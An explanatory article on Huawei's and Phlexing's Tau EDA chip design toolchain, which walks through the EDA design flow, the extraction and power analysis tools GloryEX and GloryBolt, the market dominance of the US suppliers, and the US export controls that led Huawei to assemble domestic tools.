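# Tau EDA: Huawei's attempt to replace American chip design software

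## What does chip design software do?

On 24 November 2026, at a Huawei forum in Beijing, the Chinese software company Phlexing presented Tau EDA, a chain of Chinese chip design programs that Huawei had connected and tried on a real chip project (凤凰网, *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证*, 2026). Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic toolchain (TechNode, *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project*, 2026).

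Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design a chip and check it before it is manufactured. A chip is a piece of silicon with tiny electrical switches, called transistors, connected by layers of metal wires above them. In the 1960s and 1970s, people drew the transistors and wires by hand. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes technicians cutting each layer of a chip out of red film with knives, a method used up to Intel's 8080 processor. One slip of the blade could ruin weeks of work. A flagship chip now holds 50 to 200 billion transistors, and software does nearly all of the drawing and much of the checking.

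Checking the design matters because mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found. Most design companies don't own a factory. They send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, and the foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer. If the chips come back faulty, the designers must correct the layout, pay for new masks and wait for new chips. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that, for the most advanced processes, one such repeat costs $50 million to $100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months.

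Chips often need more than one manufacturing attempt. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by Siemens EDA, found that only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first manufactured version was good enough, down from 14.4% two years earlier. Unusually many respondents work on processors and AI accelerators, so the figure probably describes difficult chips better than the whole industry. Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells checking software.

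### From code to gates

A small circuit might keep a running total. It stores a 16-bit number, and at every tick of a clock it adds an incoming 16-bit number and stores the new total. AI chips contain thousands of these circuits because they mostly multiply numbers and add up the products.

The design starts as a written specification, which an engineer turns into a few lines of code in a hardware description language, usually SystemVerilog. The code states what each flip-flop, a storage element that holds one bit, should hold after the next tick of the clock. The clock is a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. Flip-flops take in a new bit only when it ticks, which keeps the whole chip in step. The adder sits between the flip-flops and has no memory; it produces a sum from whatever arrives at its inputs. A program called a linter checks the code for mistakes, such as leaving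 only 16 bits for a sum that needs 17. An error found at this point takes a few minutes to fix. Wong and colleagues note that only 20% to 30% of the code for a full chip is new; the rest comes as licensed blocks from companies such as Arm.

Next, a simulator takes the code and a set of test inputs, computes what the circuit would do, and compares the answers with those of a separate reference model. It lists any mismatches and records which parts of the code the tests have exercised. For the running total, there are about 4.3 billion combinations of stored and incoming numbers, few enough to test one by one. With 32-bit numbers there would be about 18 billion billion, and a simulator that tried a billion every second would need nearly 600 years. Engineers therefore define which inputs are legal and have the tool pick millions of them at random. For the most sensitive parts they also use formal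 verification, software that proves mathematically that a property holds for every input, though it runs out of capacity on circuits that handle numbers with many bits.

Even fast simulation is too slow for whole chips, so companies load the design onto racks of reprogrammable hardware called emulators. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a flagship AI chip needs six to twelve months of continuous emulation. Checking that the design works correctly takes about half of project time according to Siemens EDA, and 60% to 70% of design time according to Kundojjala and colleagues. If the team finds a bug at this stage, it changes the code and tests again. Bugs found after the code is frozen require a formal change order and new checks of everything the change affects, and bugs not found before manufacturing end up in the chip.

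So far the running total exists only as text. Synthesis turns the text into logic gates, small groups of transistors that each compute a simple function such as "1 only if both inputs are 1". The synthesis tool takes the code, a library of ready-made gates and the designer's targets for speed, area and power, and produces a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them. The simplest adder passes the carry from one bit to the next, so the top bit can't be computed until the fifteen below it are done. Faster adders work out the carries in parallel but need more gates. The tool tries many such alternatives. It also picks a size for each gate, since a larger gate drives its wires faster but leaks more power. The library for a leading process holds tens of thousands of gate variants.

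Because the synthesis tool can introduce errors, a separate program then proves that the netlist and the code compute the same thing. If this program catches a mistranslation, engineers rerun the synthesis. A poor choice of targets is more serious, because they may not discover it until weeks later, when the gates have positions and the circuit turns out too slow.

### From gates to a layout

Placement assigns coordinates to every gate. The tool reads the netlist, the outline of each gate and a floorplan that reserves regions of the chip for its main blocks. The gates share fixed heights and sit in rows, like bricks in a wall. In the running-total circuit, the tool tries to keep the adder close to the flip-flops that feed it, because long wires would slow the circuit. But if it packs them too tightly, there is no room for the wires, and the team has to place the block again.

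Routing then draws every wire on the chip, based on the positions of the placed gates and the foundry's rules for metal lines. The wiring takes up from about 10 metal layers in a cheap phone chip to 19 in a high-performance AI processor. The lowest layers are thin and connect neighbouring gates. Higher layers are thicker and carry signals over longer distances, and the thickest ones at the top supply power and the clock. Placement and routing usually go through dozens of rounds over two or three months, so an error at this stage mostly means another round.

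A real wire delays the signal, although on the screen it is a perfect connection. The metal has resistance, which hinders the current more in a thinner or longer wire. The wire also has capacitance, meaning that it and its neighbours store electric charge, which the gate at one end has to supply before the voltage at the other end can rise. Multiplying resistance by capacitance gives a time. For example, 1,000 ohms times 10 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad) is 10 picoseconds, or 10 trillionths of a second. Doubling the length of a wire doubles both quantities and so roughly quadruples its delay, which is why tools break up long wires with extra gates that refresh the signal.

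Parasitic extraction calculates these unwanted resistances and capacitances from the layout. The tool reads the shapes of all the wires and a foundry file describing the metal layers, then outputs values for every wire. It usually produces one set for slow wiring and one for fast, because wafers vary. One of the two Phlexing tools in Tau EDA does this job. An extraction error does not alter the chip, but it carries unnoticed into every later calculation of the chip's speed and power.

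### A timing check at 3 GHz

Timing analysis asks whether every signal arrives before the next tick. It takes the netlist, tables of gate delays, the extracted wire values and the clock frequency, and it reports how much time each path has to spare. A clock of 3 GHz ticks three billion times a second, which leaves 333 picoseconds between ticks. In that time a bit of the running total must leave its flip-flop, pass through the adder and settle at the flip-flop that will store it. With invented but plausible numbers the sum looks like this:

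| Part of the path | Picoseconds |
|---|---|
| The first flip-flop puts out its bit after the tick | 30 |
| Ten gates in the adder, at 11 picoseconds each | 110 |
| The wires between them | 140 |
| The bit must hold steady before the next tick | 20 |
| Safety margin for an uneven clock and manufacturing variation | 25 |
| Total | 325 |
| Time to spare, out of 333 | 8 |

This path passes the timing check. The slowest path between any two flip-flops on the chip is called the critical path, and it limits the clock for everything else. If one path needed 400 picoseconds, all circuits on the same clock could run no faster than 2.5 GHz. In this example the wires take more time than the gates, which Wong and colleagues describe as normal in advanced processes, where transistors have become faster and wires have not kept up.

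Suppose the true wire delay is 10% higher than the extraction tool's estimate. The wires then take 154 picoseconds, the total is 339, and the path misses its limit by 6, while the report still shows 8 to spare. The safety margin covers this error, but less of it is left for everything else. If the true delay is 25% higher than the estimate, the wires take 175 picoseconds, and the path needs 335 even without the margin. The chip then fails at 3 GHz even if the factory does everything right.

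A company can sometimes still sell such a chip at a lower clock speed. A lower clock speed does not fix the opposite fault, in which a signal arrives too early and overwrites a bit before the flip-flop has safely stored it, because slowing the clock does not slow the signal. Timing tools check for both faults and repeat the analysis for chips that are manufactured fast or slow, run hot or cold, and receive high or low voltage. A 28-nanometre process, which dates from about 2011, needed five to seven such combinations, and a 3-nanometre process needs 20 to 30 or more.

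### The last checks before the factory

Power analysis checks power integrity, which means that every gate gets a steady enough supply voltage. The tool takes the layout of the supply wires and an estimate of how often the gates switch, and produces a map of voltages across the chip. The supply wires have resistance too. If a region draws 5 amperes through a hundredth of an ohm, its supply voltage drops by 0.05 volts, from 0.75 to 0.70. Gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so the 8 picoseconds to spare in the running total could disappear whenever nearby circuits are busy. An error in this analysis can lead to a chip that works on the test bench but fails under heavy load. The analysis also checks for wires that carry so much current that the moving electrons gradually push the copper out of place until the wire breaks.

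Layout checks compare the drawing with the foundry's rules and with the netlist. The first check measures widths, spacings and densities; a 3-nanometre process imposes more than 25,000 rules. The second extracts a list of connections from the shapes and compares it with the netlist to find missing wires and wires that touch by accident. Most of the violations these checks list need only a local repair, but a missed one can cause a short circuit in every chip on the wafer.

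These final runs make up sign-off, the checks that a design must pass before it goes to the factory. A failure this late is expensive even without a respin. Designers scatter spare gates over the chip so that they can fix a late logic error by rewiring. If the chip has already gone to manufacture, this repair needs new masks only for the lowest metal layers. A timing error may require larger gates in many places and a full new set of masks.

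After sign-off, the team sends the layout to the foundry as one very large file, often in GDSII, a format from 1978. This hand-over is still called "tapeout" because the file used to travel on a reel of magnetic tape. A leading-edge mask set costs around $40 million. The first chips usually come back after eight to twelve weeks, and the team can't know whether its calculations were right until then.

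### Why the tools form a chain

Each program in this sequence reads files that an earlier one wrote. Most of these files use common formats, so in principle a company can buy each tool from a different supplier. However, two tools that can open the same file may still compute different delays from it.

Getting the tools to agree is the harder part. A placement tool has to re-estimate delays repeatedly as it moves gates, so it uses quicker arithmetic than the sign-off tool does. If it estimates 315 picoseconds for the running total and the sign-off tool later finds 340, it has stopped improving a path that will fail. If it errs the other way, it has used extra area and power on a path that was already fast enough. With billions of transistors, small disagreements can keep a team going back and forth between layout and sign-off for weeks. Wong and colleagues describe how suppliers responded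 by merging stages. Synopsys, a large American supplier, put synthesis, placement, routing and timing analysis on a single data model so that they all use the same numbers. Anyone who builds a flow from several companies' products has to make them agree without a shared data model.

Changing one tool also means redoing the steps that follow it. A new synthesis tool produces a different netlist, which needs new placement and routing, followed by new extraction, timing, power and layout checks. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that this sequence ties customers to their suppliers more firmly than the merits of any single program do.

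The design software also depends on the foundry, which supplies all the physical facts in the example (gate delays, wire resistance, spacing rules) in a package called a process design kit, or PDK. The kit contains the outlines and delay tables of the standard gates, models of the transistors, the files for extraction and the layout rules. The foundry discloses only what designers need to know about the result, not how it makes the chip. It also keeps revising the kit. Early versions are based on simulation alone, and later ones on measurements from test chips. Customers had an early kit for Intel's 18A process, version 0.3, in September 2022. Intel released version 1.0 in July 2024 and launched its first processors on the process in January 2026. Foundries also keep issuing smaller updates, which Richardson and Aarne roughly estimate in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*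 at about one a month on average.

A PDK works only with tools that interpret it correctly, so foundries test and certify those tools. According to the market research firm ABI Research, the largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, worked with Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys in September 2025 to certify its latest design workflows. Foundries develop PDKs with the software suppliers about two years before production, and they prescribe which programs customers must use for the final checks. A new supplier needs confidential foundry data to make its tool accurate, but a foundry has little reason to spend engineers' time on a tool that no customer uses yet.

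One weak tool can therefore stop a design. A company with excellent tools for nine stages but no reliable extraction tool cannot know before manufacturing whether its chip will run at 3 GHz. It can add a larger safety margin and accept a slower chip, or it can pay for masks and test the manufactured chip.

### Who sells the tools

Three companies supply most of this software. Synopsys and Cadence are American. The third, Siemens EDA, belongs to a German group but is the former Mentor Graphics, an American company that Siemens bought in 2017. At the advanced end, which Kundojjala and colleagues set at 7 nanometres and below, each stage has one or two dominant products:

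| Stage | Leading products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | VCS (Synopsys); Xcelium (Cadence) | 45–50%; 40–45% |
| Synthesis | Design Compiler (Synopsys) | 84–85% |
| Placement and routing | IC Compiler II, Fusion Compiler (Synopsys); Innovus (Cadence) | nearly all, between the two companies |
| Parasitic extraction | StarRC (Synopsys) | no figure |
| Timing analysis | PrimeTime (Synopsys) | over 90% |
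| Power analysis | RedHawk-SC (Synopsys); Voltus (Cadence) | no figure |
| Layout checks | Calibre (Siemens) | over 85% |

Their combined share of world revenue depends on what one counts. Kundojjala and colleagues put it at over 85%, or about $16 billion of an $18 billion market in 2025. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025) forecasts shares for the same year of 32% for Cadence, 30% for Synopsys and 13% for Siemens, or 75% in total.

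Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the market. The industry's trade body, the ESD Alliance (2025), counted $5.09 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2025, and adding its figures for the other three quarters gives about $21.2 billion for the year. The $16 billion is also about 75% of that total, but this is only a rough match because the $16 billion includes engineering simulation software that Synopsys acquired in 2025. The trade body also counts licensed circuit designs, which many other firms sell and which made up 41% of revenue in the ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Three quarters is a fair figure for the industry in this broad sense, but the share is likely to be higher for design tools alone.

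Mentor's history shows how risky it is to replace such a toolset. At the end of the 1980s it was the largest supplier, and its managers decided to rewrite the entire product line from scratch. The new version came out years late, in 1992, slow and full of bugs, and Mentor fell to third place and stayed there. Kundojjala and colleagues infer that no newcomer can build a full set of tools from nothing. One case from the early 1990s is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and Tau EDA joins existing programs instead of starting over. Mentor survived, largely because of Calibre. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require designs to pass Calibre before they will manufacture them, so a supplier with 13% of the revenue controls a check that almost every advanced chip has to pass.

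## What was announced in November 2026, and what do the two named tools do?

The seventh Huawei Innovation and Intellectual Property Forum was mostly about patents. Huawei said its patent licensing agreements were worth more than $6.9 billion in total. Its researchers presented four inventions, including the Tau scaling law, the company's plan to improve chips by shortening signal delays. Two partner companies also described technology they had developed with Huawei. Toshiyasu Ito of Yamaichi Electronics spoke about optical links placed close to processors, and He Qing spoke about Tau EDA.

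Huawei published very little about the toolchain. Its press release, which ran on LiveNews.co.nz as *Invent to Excel, Open to Empower* (2026), mentions nothing about Tau EDA beyond He's "joint innovation and open engagement with Huawei" in it. The release does not claim a first, mention a chip project or name any products. The Chinese text, *卓越创新、开放共赢 华为举办第七届创新和知识产权论坛* (edited by 王, 2026), is labelled as commercial content and is just as brief about Tau EDA. A longer account of the forum, 法治网's *对外专利许可协议累计金额超69亿美元|华为第七届创新和知识产权论坛成功举办* (2026), does not mention Phlexing or EDA.

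The claim of the industry's first successful integration therefore rests on journalists' reports of a talk by He, who runs a company that sells two of the tools. TechNode took its account from the Chinese technology site IT Home. The claim is also limited to integration. Huawei had already said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for processes of 14 nanometres and above, and He described joining such tools into one working sequence as the new step.

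凤凰网 reports that the chain had completed 串联验证, roughly "validation in series", on an actual chip project. The term suggests that engineers ran the tools one after another. Such a run can succeed even if some of the numbers passed between tools are wrong. To check them, engineers have to compare them with the results of established tools or with measurements on the manufactured chip. None of the accounts mentions either comparison for this project. ITBear's compiled report *华为联合行芯打通国产EDA工具链 韬EDA完成项目验证* adds that Chinese tools still have to prove their accuracy, reliability in mass production and ability to handle complex designs.

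Joining tools from different companies is still an achievement. In May 2026 the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) quoted Zhang Kefei on AI agents that might one day operate design tools from every supplier. Zhang said this would depend on a common interface standard, which the industry had not yet agreed on. Without one, someone has to work out the connections between individual tools, and a large customer is better placed to do this than a small supplier. According to TechNode, Huawei coordinated chip designers, foundries and packaging companies around a real design workflow. Foundries have little reason to support a tool without customers, and Huawei's involvement could also ease that problem because Huawei is the customer.

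### Whose software is it?

Phlexing is a software company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. 王 gives its full name as 杭州行芯科技有限公司, which marks it as a limited liability company. Chinese stock exchanges list only joint-stock companies, so Phlexing does not have to publish accounts as a listed competitor would. He Qing is its chairman and general manager. Phlexing has spent several years developing tools with Huawei. The two products that He Qing named, GloryEX and GloryBolt, analyse a finished or nearly finished layout. GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires, and GloryBolt checks the power supply.

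Some headlines described the software as Huawei's own. *Tau-Scaling-CPUs*, Hüber's report for the German site ComputerBase, says in its headline that Huawei is developing its own EDA tools, and in its text that Huawei worked out two new tools to complete the chain. Hüber's source was the website Huawei Central, whose article address contains the words "in-house EDA tool". But according to the Chinese accounts, Phlexing sells the two named programs, other Chinese companies supplied the rest, and Huawei connected them. Huawei did the connecting work in-house and helped develop the two programs, but the chain as a whole is not in-house.

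The word "new" is also doubtful. The partners count 27 new product features for 2025, so at least one product must have existed before the forum. Hüber also calls the toolchain complete, while ITBear describes only a move towards covering the full design flow. The two named tools cover two of the seven design stages listed above. Nobody has named the programs for simulation, synthesis, placement and routing, timing analysis or layout checks.

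### The joint process design kit

In 2024 Huawei and Phlexing began developing a PDK together. A PDK normally covers a single manufacturing process. The Chinese reports call this one a 融合 ("fused" or "integrated") kit. ITBear says it should support designs that combine several processes, scales and structures.

Such a kit makes sense for stacked chips. A company might make the upper layer of a chip in one process and the lower layer in an older, cheaper one, then bond the two. Each process has its own PDK, with its own names for metal layers and its own wire data. Neither kit describes the bond, because it belongs to neither process. When a signal runs from the upper layer to the lower one, the tools need a single consistent description of the whole route. Someone has to measure the bond's electrical properties and record them in a form the tools can read, so the software supplier, the foundry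 and the bonding company have to cooperate.

The partners' joint project delivered 27 new product features in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and they plan 30 more for 2027. These figures cover the whole project, not just the PDK. They show that the partners are still working on the product and do not consider it finished. They are weak evidence of its quality, because a feature can be anything from a new file format to a new method of calculation, and the partners have not published a list.

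### What Huawei and Phlexing did not disclose

| Open point | What the reports contain |
|---|---|
| The chip | "An actual chip project"; Hüber notes that Huawei gave no details |
| Whether a factory made it | Nothing |
| The manufacturing process | No foundry and no process generation |
| The other tools | "Other Chinese EDA tools", without names or number |
| Accuracy | No comparison with StarRC, RedHawk-SC, Voltus or measured chips |
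| American software | No statement on whether engineers also used any in the project |

The most important missing detail for judging the difficulty is the manufacturing process. A 28-nanometre chip has wider wires and far fewer layout rules than a 7- or 5-nanometre chip, so a tool chain that works for the older process may fail for the newer ones. The size of the design also matters, because a test on a small controller would be weak evidence that the tools can handle a flagship phone processor or AI chip.

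The other tools are hard to guess. A full flow needs a program for placement and routing, which some Chinese companies sell. But in October 2026 Empyrean, the leading Chinese EDA company, conceded in an investment announcement that domestic placement and routing tools still lagged behind international ones, as 陈 (2026) reported in *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪*. TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026) describes another candidate, a Peking University prototype from May 2026 that optimises the wiring of chips built with LogicFolding, Huawei's method of spreading one circuit over stacked layers. None of the November accounts mentions the prototype, and there is no evidence that it was part of the chain.

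The easiest way to find errors in a new extraction tool is to run an established one on the same layout and compare the results. If Huawei's engineers did this, they know how accurate the chain is, but the project depended on American software as a reference. Otherwise, they had to rely on field solvers, test chips or the finished product to find mistakes.

### GloryEX: from shapes to resistance and capacitance

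Resistance is the easier of the two quantities to calculate. For a straight wire it is

R = ρ · L / (w · t)

where L is the length, w the width, t the thickness and ρ the resistivity, a property of the metal. Take a copper wire 10 micrometres long, 40 nanometres wide and 80 nanometres thick. With the textbook resistivity of copper, 1.7 microohm-centimetres, its resistance would be 53 ohms. In a wire this narrow, however, electrons keep colliding with the walls, and a lining that stops copper from leaking into the insulator takes up some of the width. A resistivity of about 4 is more realistic and gives 125 ohms. The tool therefore needs a table from the foundry with the effective resistivity for each layer and wire width. It also adds the resistance of every vertical connection between layers.

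Capacitance is harder because it depends on everything nearby. The simplest formula treats two facing metal surfaces as flat plates:

C = ε · A / d

A is the facing area, d is the distance between the surfaces, and ε is a property of the insulator. Suppose the same wire has a neighbour 40 nanometres away on each side and metal 80 nanometres above and below, with an insulator whose ε is three times that of empty space. The formula gives 0.53 femtofarads for each side and 0.13 each for the top and bottom, about 1.3 in total. The true value is probably closer to 2 femtofarads, because the formula leaves out the electric field that bulges out at the edges of the wire and reaches metal further away.

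The tool must report the capacitance to each neighbour separately because its effect depends on how that neighbour switches. If the neighbour switches in the opposite direction at the same time, the voltage between the two wires changes by twice as much as it would if the neighbour stayed still, so their shared capacitance counts double. If both wires switch together, it doesn't count. With the plate values above, the wire's effective capacitance ranges from 0.27 femtofarads, when both neighbours switch with it, to 2.4 when both switch against it. Timing analysis needs both extremes because the signal may arrive late at the higher value and early at the lower one.

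Extraction also has to preserve where the resistance and capacitance sit along the wire. A wire of the same cross-section but 100 micrometres long would have a resistance of 1,250 ohms and a capacitance of about 20 femtofarads. The standard estimate of its delay is 12.5 picoseconds, half the product of the two, because the charge for the near end of the wire passes through almost none of the resistance. If all the charge had to travel through the entire resistance, the delay would be 25 picoseconds. The extraction tool therefore divides long wires into segments, each with its own small resistance and capacitance. The timing tool then calculates the delay from this network and the strength of the gate that drives it.

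### Field solvers and precomputed patterns

The most accurate way to find capacitance is to calculate the electric field itself. A program that does this is a field solver. It sets one wire to 1 volt and all the others to 0, then finds the voltage φ at every point in the insulator from the equation

∇ · (ε ∇φ) = 0

which expresses that no field lines begin or end in the insulator, because there is no free charge there. From the field at the surface of each wire, the solver calculates the charge on it. Capacitance is charge divided by voltage, so at 1 volt the size of each charge directly gives the capacitance to that wire.

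One kind of solver divides the space into a grid and calculates the voltage at each grid point from its neighbours. With a point every 5 nanometres, a box 1 micrometre wide and 1 micrometre high around the 10-micrometre wire contains 80 million points. Another kind uses random walks instead. Each walk starts at a random point close to the wire. The solver draws the largest metal-free cube around that point, jumps to a random place on the cube's surface, and repeats this until it lands on a conductor. After many walks, the share that ends on each conductor, suitably weighted, gives the wire's capacitance to that conductor. The method runs well on many processors at once, but reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many walks.

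Neither kind is practical to run on every wire in every design round. If a solver needed one second for each of 100 million connections, a single processor core would take more than three years. A thousand cores would need 28 hours. The team would also have to repeat the run for slow and fast wiring, and again after larger changes to the layout.

Extraction tools for whole chips therefore rely on computation done mostly in advance. The software supplier runs a field solver on a large set of small, typical arrangements of wires and stores the results. With ten wire widths and ten spacings on each side, there are 1,000 arrangements for each choice of layers above and below. When the tool later reads a real layout, it cuts the wires into short pieces, looks up the closest stored arrangements and interpolates between them. This takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to run the solver on the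 whole layout. The results may be inaccurate for shapes that resemble none of the stored arrangements, such as irregular wiring inside a gate or an unusual gap above a wire. Companies can use the slower solver for these places and for the most critical signals. It is unclear from the reports of the forum which of these methods GloryEX uses.

### How engineers judge an extraction tool

The usual test compares the tool's values with a field solver's for a large sample of wires and reports the average error and the spread. Many wires can have large errors even when the average is low. For example, if a tool's errors averaged zero and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, about 2,700 of a million wires would be off by more than 6%. In the running-total circuit, underestimating the wire delay by 6% would hide a violation of the limit. Testers ignore percentage errors for very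 small capacitances, where a large relative error has no practical effect.

Whether the errors cancel out matters as much as their size. If a path contains ten similar wires and each has an independent error of 2%, the error for the whole path is typically about 0.6%. If the tool underestimates every wire in a metal layer by 2%, the errors don't cancel because they are all in the same direction.

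A field solver can't catch mistakes in the foundry's data, because it uses the same data as the extraction tool. If the file gives a metal thickness of 80 nanometres and the factory produces 72, both programs will underestimate the resistance by 10%. Only measurements on manufactured wafers reveal the error. Foundries make test chips with long wires, comb-shaped capacitors and ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose frequency depends on the delay of the gates and wires in them. They compare the measurements with the calculated values and correct the file. An extraction tool's accuracy therefore depends partly on a close relationship with a foundry, and the joint PDK may be more valuable to GloryEX than any single feature.

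Stacked chips make the calculation harder, and both 凤凰网 and TechNode report that the collaboration covers them. A tool for ordinary chips models only insulation and packaging above the top metal layer. Hybrid bonding joins two wafers face to face through copper pads, so another chip's wiring sits above that layer instead. A tool for stacked chips has to read both layouts in their bonded position and include the capacitance between them. It also has to calculate the resistance and capacitance of the pads, which change if the wafers are slightly misaligned. Hüber writes that Huang Yu, Huawei's chief scientist for semiconductors, had earlier called EDA tools the greatest challenge for Tau scaling.

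### GloryBolt: the supply network as a system of equations

GloryBolt checks power integrity, which means how steady the supply voltage is. Power reaches the gates through a mesh of metal wires that gets finer from the top layers down.

To calculate how far the voltage drops along the way, a power analysis tool treats the mesh as a set of points connected by resistors. At each point, the current that arrives must equal the current that leaves. Writing this down for all the points gives a system of linear equations:

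G · v = i

The list i contains the current the circuits draw at each point, and v contains the unknown voltage drops. The matrix G contains the conductances of the wires, which are the inverse of their resistances.

A mesh with two points is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that a wire of 5 milliohms leads from the supply to point 1, where the circuits draw 2 amperes. Another wire of 5 milliohms leads on to point 2, where they draw 3 amperes. Each wire has a conductance of 200 siemens (1 divided by 0.005), so the equations are

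400 · v₁ − 200 · v₂ = 2

−200 · v₁ + 200 · v₂ = 3

The solution is v₁ = 0.025 volts and v₂ = 0.040 volts. Ohm's law gives the same answer. All 5 amperes flow through the wire from the supply, where the voltage drops by 25 millivolts, and 3 of them continue to point 2, where it drops by another 15 millivolts.

The supply network of a large chip can have a billion points. A full matrix for it would have a billion billion entries, too many to store, but almost all of them are zero because each point connects to only a handful of others. The tool stores only the rest, perhaps five billion. Much of the difficulty of writing such a tool is solving systems of this size within hours. One approach is to start with a guess and improve it step by step until the equations balance closely enough.

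This calculation uses average currents. Real currents jump whenever many gates switch at once, and the chip then lives for a moment on charge stored nearby. Adding the capacitances C turns the equations into

C · dv/dt + G · v = i(t)

The tool splits time into short steps and solves a system like the earlier one at each step. If a block draws an extra 5 amperes for one nanosecond, it uses an extra 5 billionths of a coulomb of charge. If all of this charge comes from 100 nanofarads of nearby capacitance, the voltage falls by 50 millivolts before the supply responds. This drop might not appear in an analysis of average current.

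The least certain input is i, because it depends on what the chip is doing. Engineers can simulate the chip running real software to see when every gate switches, but a simulation covers only a very short stretch of operation and may miss the worst moment. They can also have the tool assume how often each gate switches. If the assumed rate is too low, the chip may fail under a heavy load. If it is too high, they add more supply wires than the chip needs, which leaves less room for signals.

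### Why low voltages leave less room

Design teams often set a limit for the drop as a share of the supply voltage, for example 5%. From this limit they can work out how much resistance a block can tolerate between the supply and its gates. A block that consumes power P at voltage V draws a current of P/V. The permitted drop is 0.05 · V, so the highest permitted resistance is

R = 0.05 · V² / P

For a block that consumes 5 watts:

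| Supply voltage | Current | Permitted drop | Highest resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 V | 5.9 A | 42.5 mV | 7.2 milliohms |
| 0.70 V | 7.1 A | 35 mV | 4.9 milliohms |
| 0.55 V | 9.1 A | 27.5 mV | 3.0 milliohms |

Lowering the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts cuts the permitted resistance by more than half, because the block draws more current and tolerates a smaller voltage drop. A 1-milliohm error in the calculated resistance equals 14% of the permitted resistance at 0.85 volts and 33% at 0.55 volts. Designers still want low voltages because the energy per switching operation is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage.

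A 5% drop in voltage also slows the gates more when the voltage is already low. A common approximation is that a gate's delay is proportional to V / (V − V_t)^1.3, where V is the supply voltage and V_t is the threshold voltage at which the gate's transistors begin to conduct. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, a 5% drop makes a gate about 5.5% slower at 0.85 volts and 10.5% slower at 0.55. In the running-total circuit, the ten gates of the adder took 110 picoseconds. Slowing them by 5.5% adds 6 picoseconds and leaves only 2 of the 8 spare picoseconds, before counting the slowdown in the flip-flops.

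### Wires that wear out

Power analysis also checks for electromigration, the gradual displacement of copper atoms by the current. In the 40-by-80-nanometre wire from the earlier example, a current of 50 microamperes amounts to 1.6 million amperes per square centimetre, compared with less than 700 in a household cable that carries 10 amperes through 1.5 square millimetres of copper. The drifting atoms leave gaps that raise the wire's resistance, so the voltage at its far end falls even before the wire breaks.

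Engineers estimate the lifetime t of a wire with Black's equation:

t = A · j⁻ⁿ · e^(E/kT)

Here j is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and E the energy an atom needs to move. The foundry determines A, n and E by overloading test wires at high temperatures until they fail. With n = 2, doubling the current density cuts the lifetime to a quarter. With E = 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, heating the wire from 105 to 115 °C halves the lifetime. The tool calculates the current in every supply wire from the voltages it has already found and lists the wires that exceed the foundry's limit. Designers then widen those wires or add parallel ones.

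The conductances in G come from extraction. If the extracted resistance of the supply wires is 10% too low, the calculated voltage drops will be about 10% too small. Two tools from one supplier can exchange data more easily, but an error in a shared wire model could then affect both the calculated signal delays and the calculated supply voltages.

In a stacked chip, the current for one layer often has to pass through the other, so the tool must solve for both layers together. If two layers each consumed 5 watts at 0.55 volts and shared the entire supply path, the path would carry 18 amperes, and the highest permitted resistance would fall from 3 milliohms to 1.5.

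## How did export controls lead Huawei to replace its design tools?

Huawei spent years connecting Chinese design tools mainly because it could no longer buy American ones after May 2019. The United States has restricted design software several times since 2020, but those rules mainly affected other Chinese companies, because Huawei already needed a licence for any American design software.

| Date | What needed an American licence | Target | New for Huawei? |
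|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | All American goods, software and technology | Huawei and 68 affiliates | Yes |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign-made chips and chip designs that depend on American software or equipment | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Yes |
| August 2022 | Design software for gate-all-around transistors, the newest type | Buyers in China and some other countries | No |
| December 2024 | Design software for advanced chips to be made in China; some software for chip packaging | Mainly buyers in China | No |
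| May to July 2025 | Ordinary chip design software | All buyers in China | No |

### The ban on Huawei

The Entity List is a US government register of foreign organisations that may not receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, added Huawei on 16 May 2019. According to its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), it did so because prosecutors in New York had charged Huawei with 13 offences, including the unlicensed supply of American technology and services to Iran.

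The 68 affiliates on the list include HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs Huawei's chips. Officials refuse licences to supply any of these companies by default. The ban covers even everyday, non-sensitive goods, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019). In August 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019) put another 46 affiliates on the same terms, because the bureau expected Huawei to use them to get around the ban.

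For design software, the ban covers new programs and updates from all three large suppliers, including Siemens, whose tools are of American origin.

After the ban, Huawei still had the programs already on its computers. It had been selling a phone processor made in TSMC's 7-nanometre process since 2018, so its engineers had tools good enough for that process. In October 2020, 17 months after the listing, it launched a 5-nanometre processor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC also made. The harm from losing updates comes more gradually. Richardson and Aarne quote Chinese writers who warn that an old version of a design tool soon stops matching the foundry's files.

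A second step in 2020 did more immediate damage. The United States claims authority over some goods made abroad if American technology, software or tools were used to make them. In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied this authority to chip designs that HiSilicon produced with American software, and to chips that a foreign foundry made from HiSilicon's designs with American equipment. In August 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips designed by other companies if Huawei was the buyer. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in mid-September.

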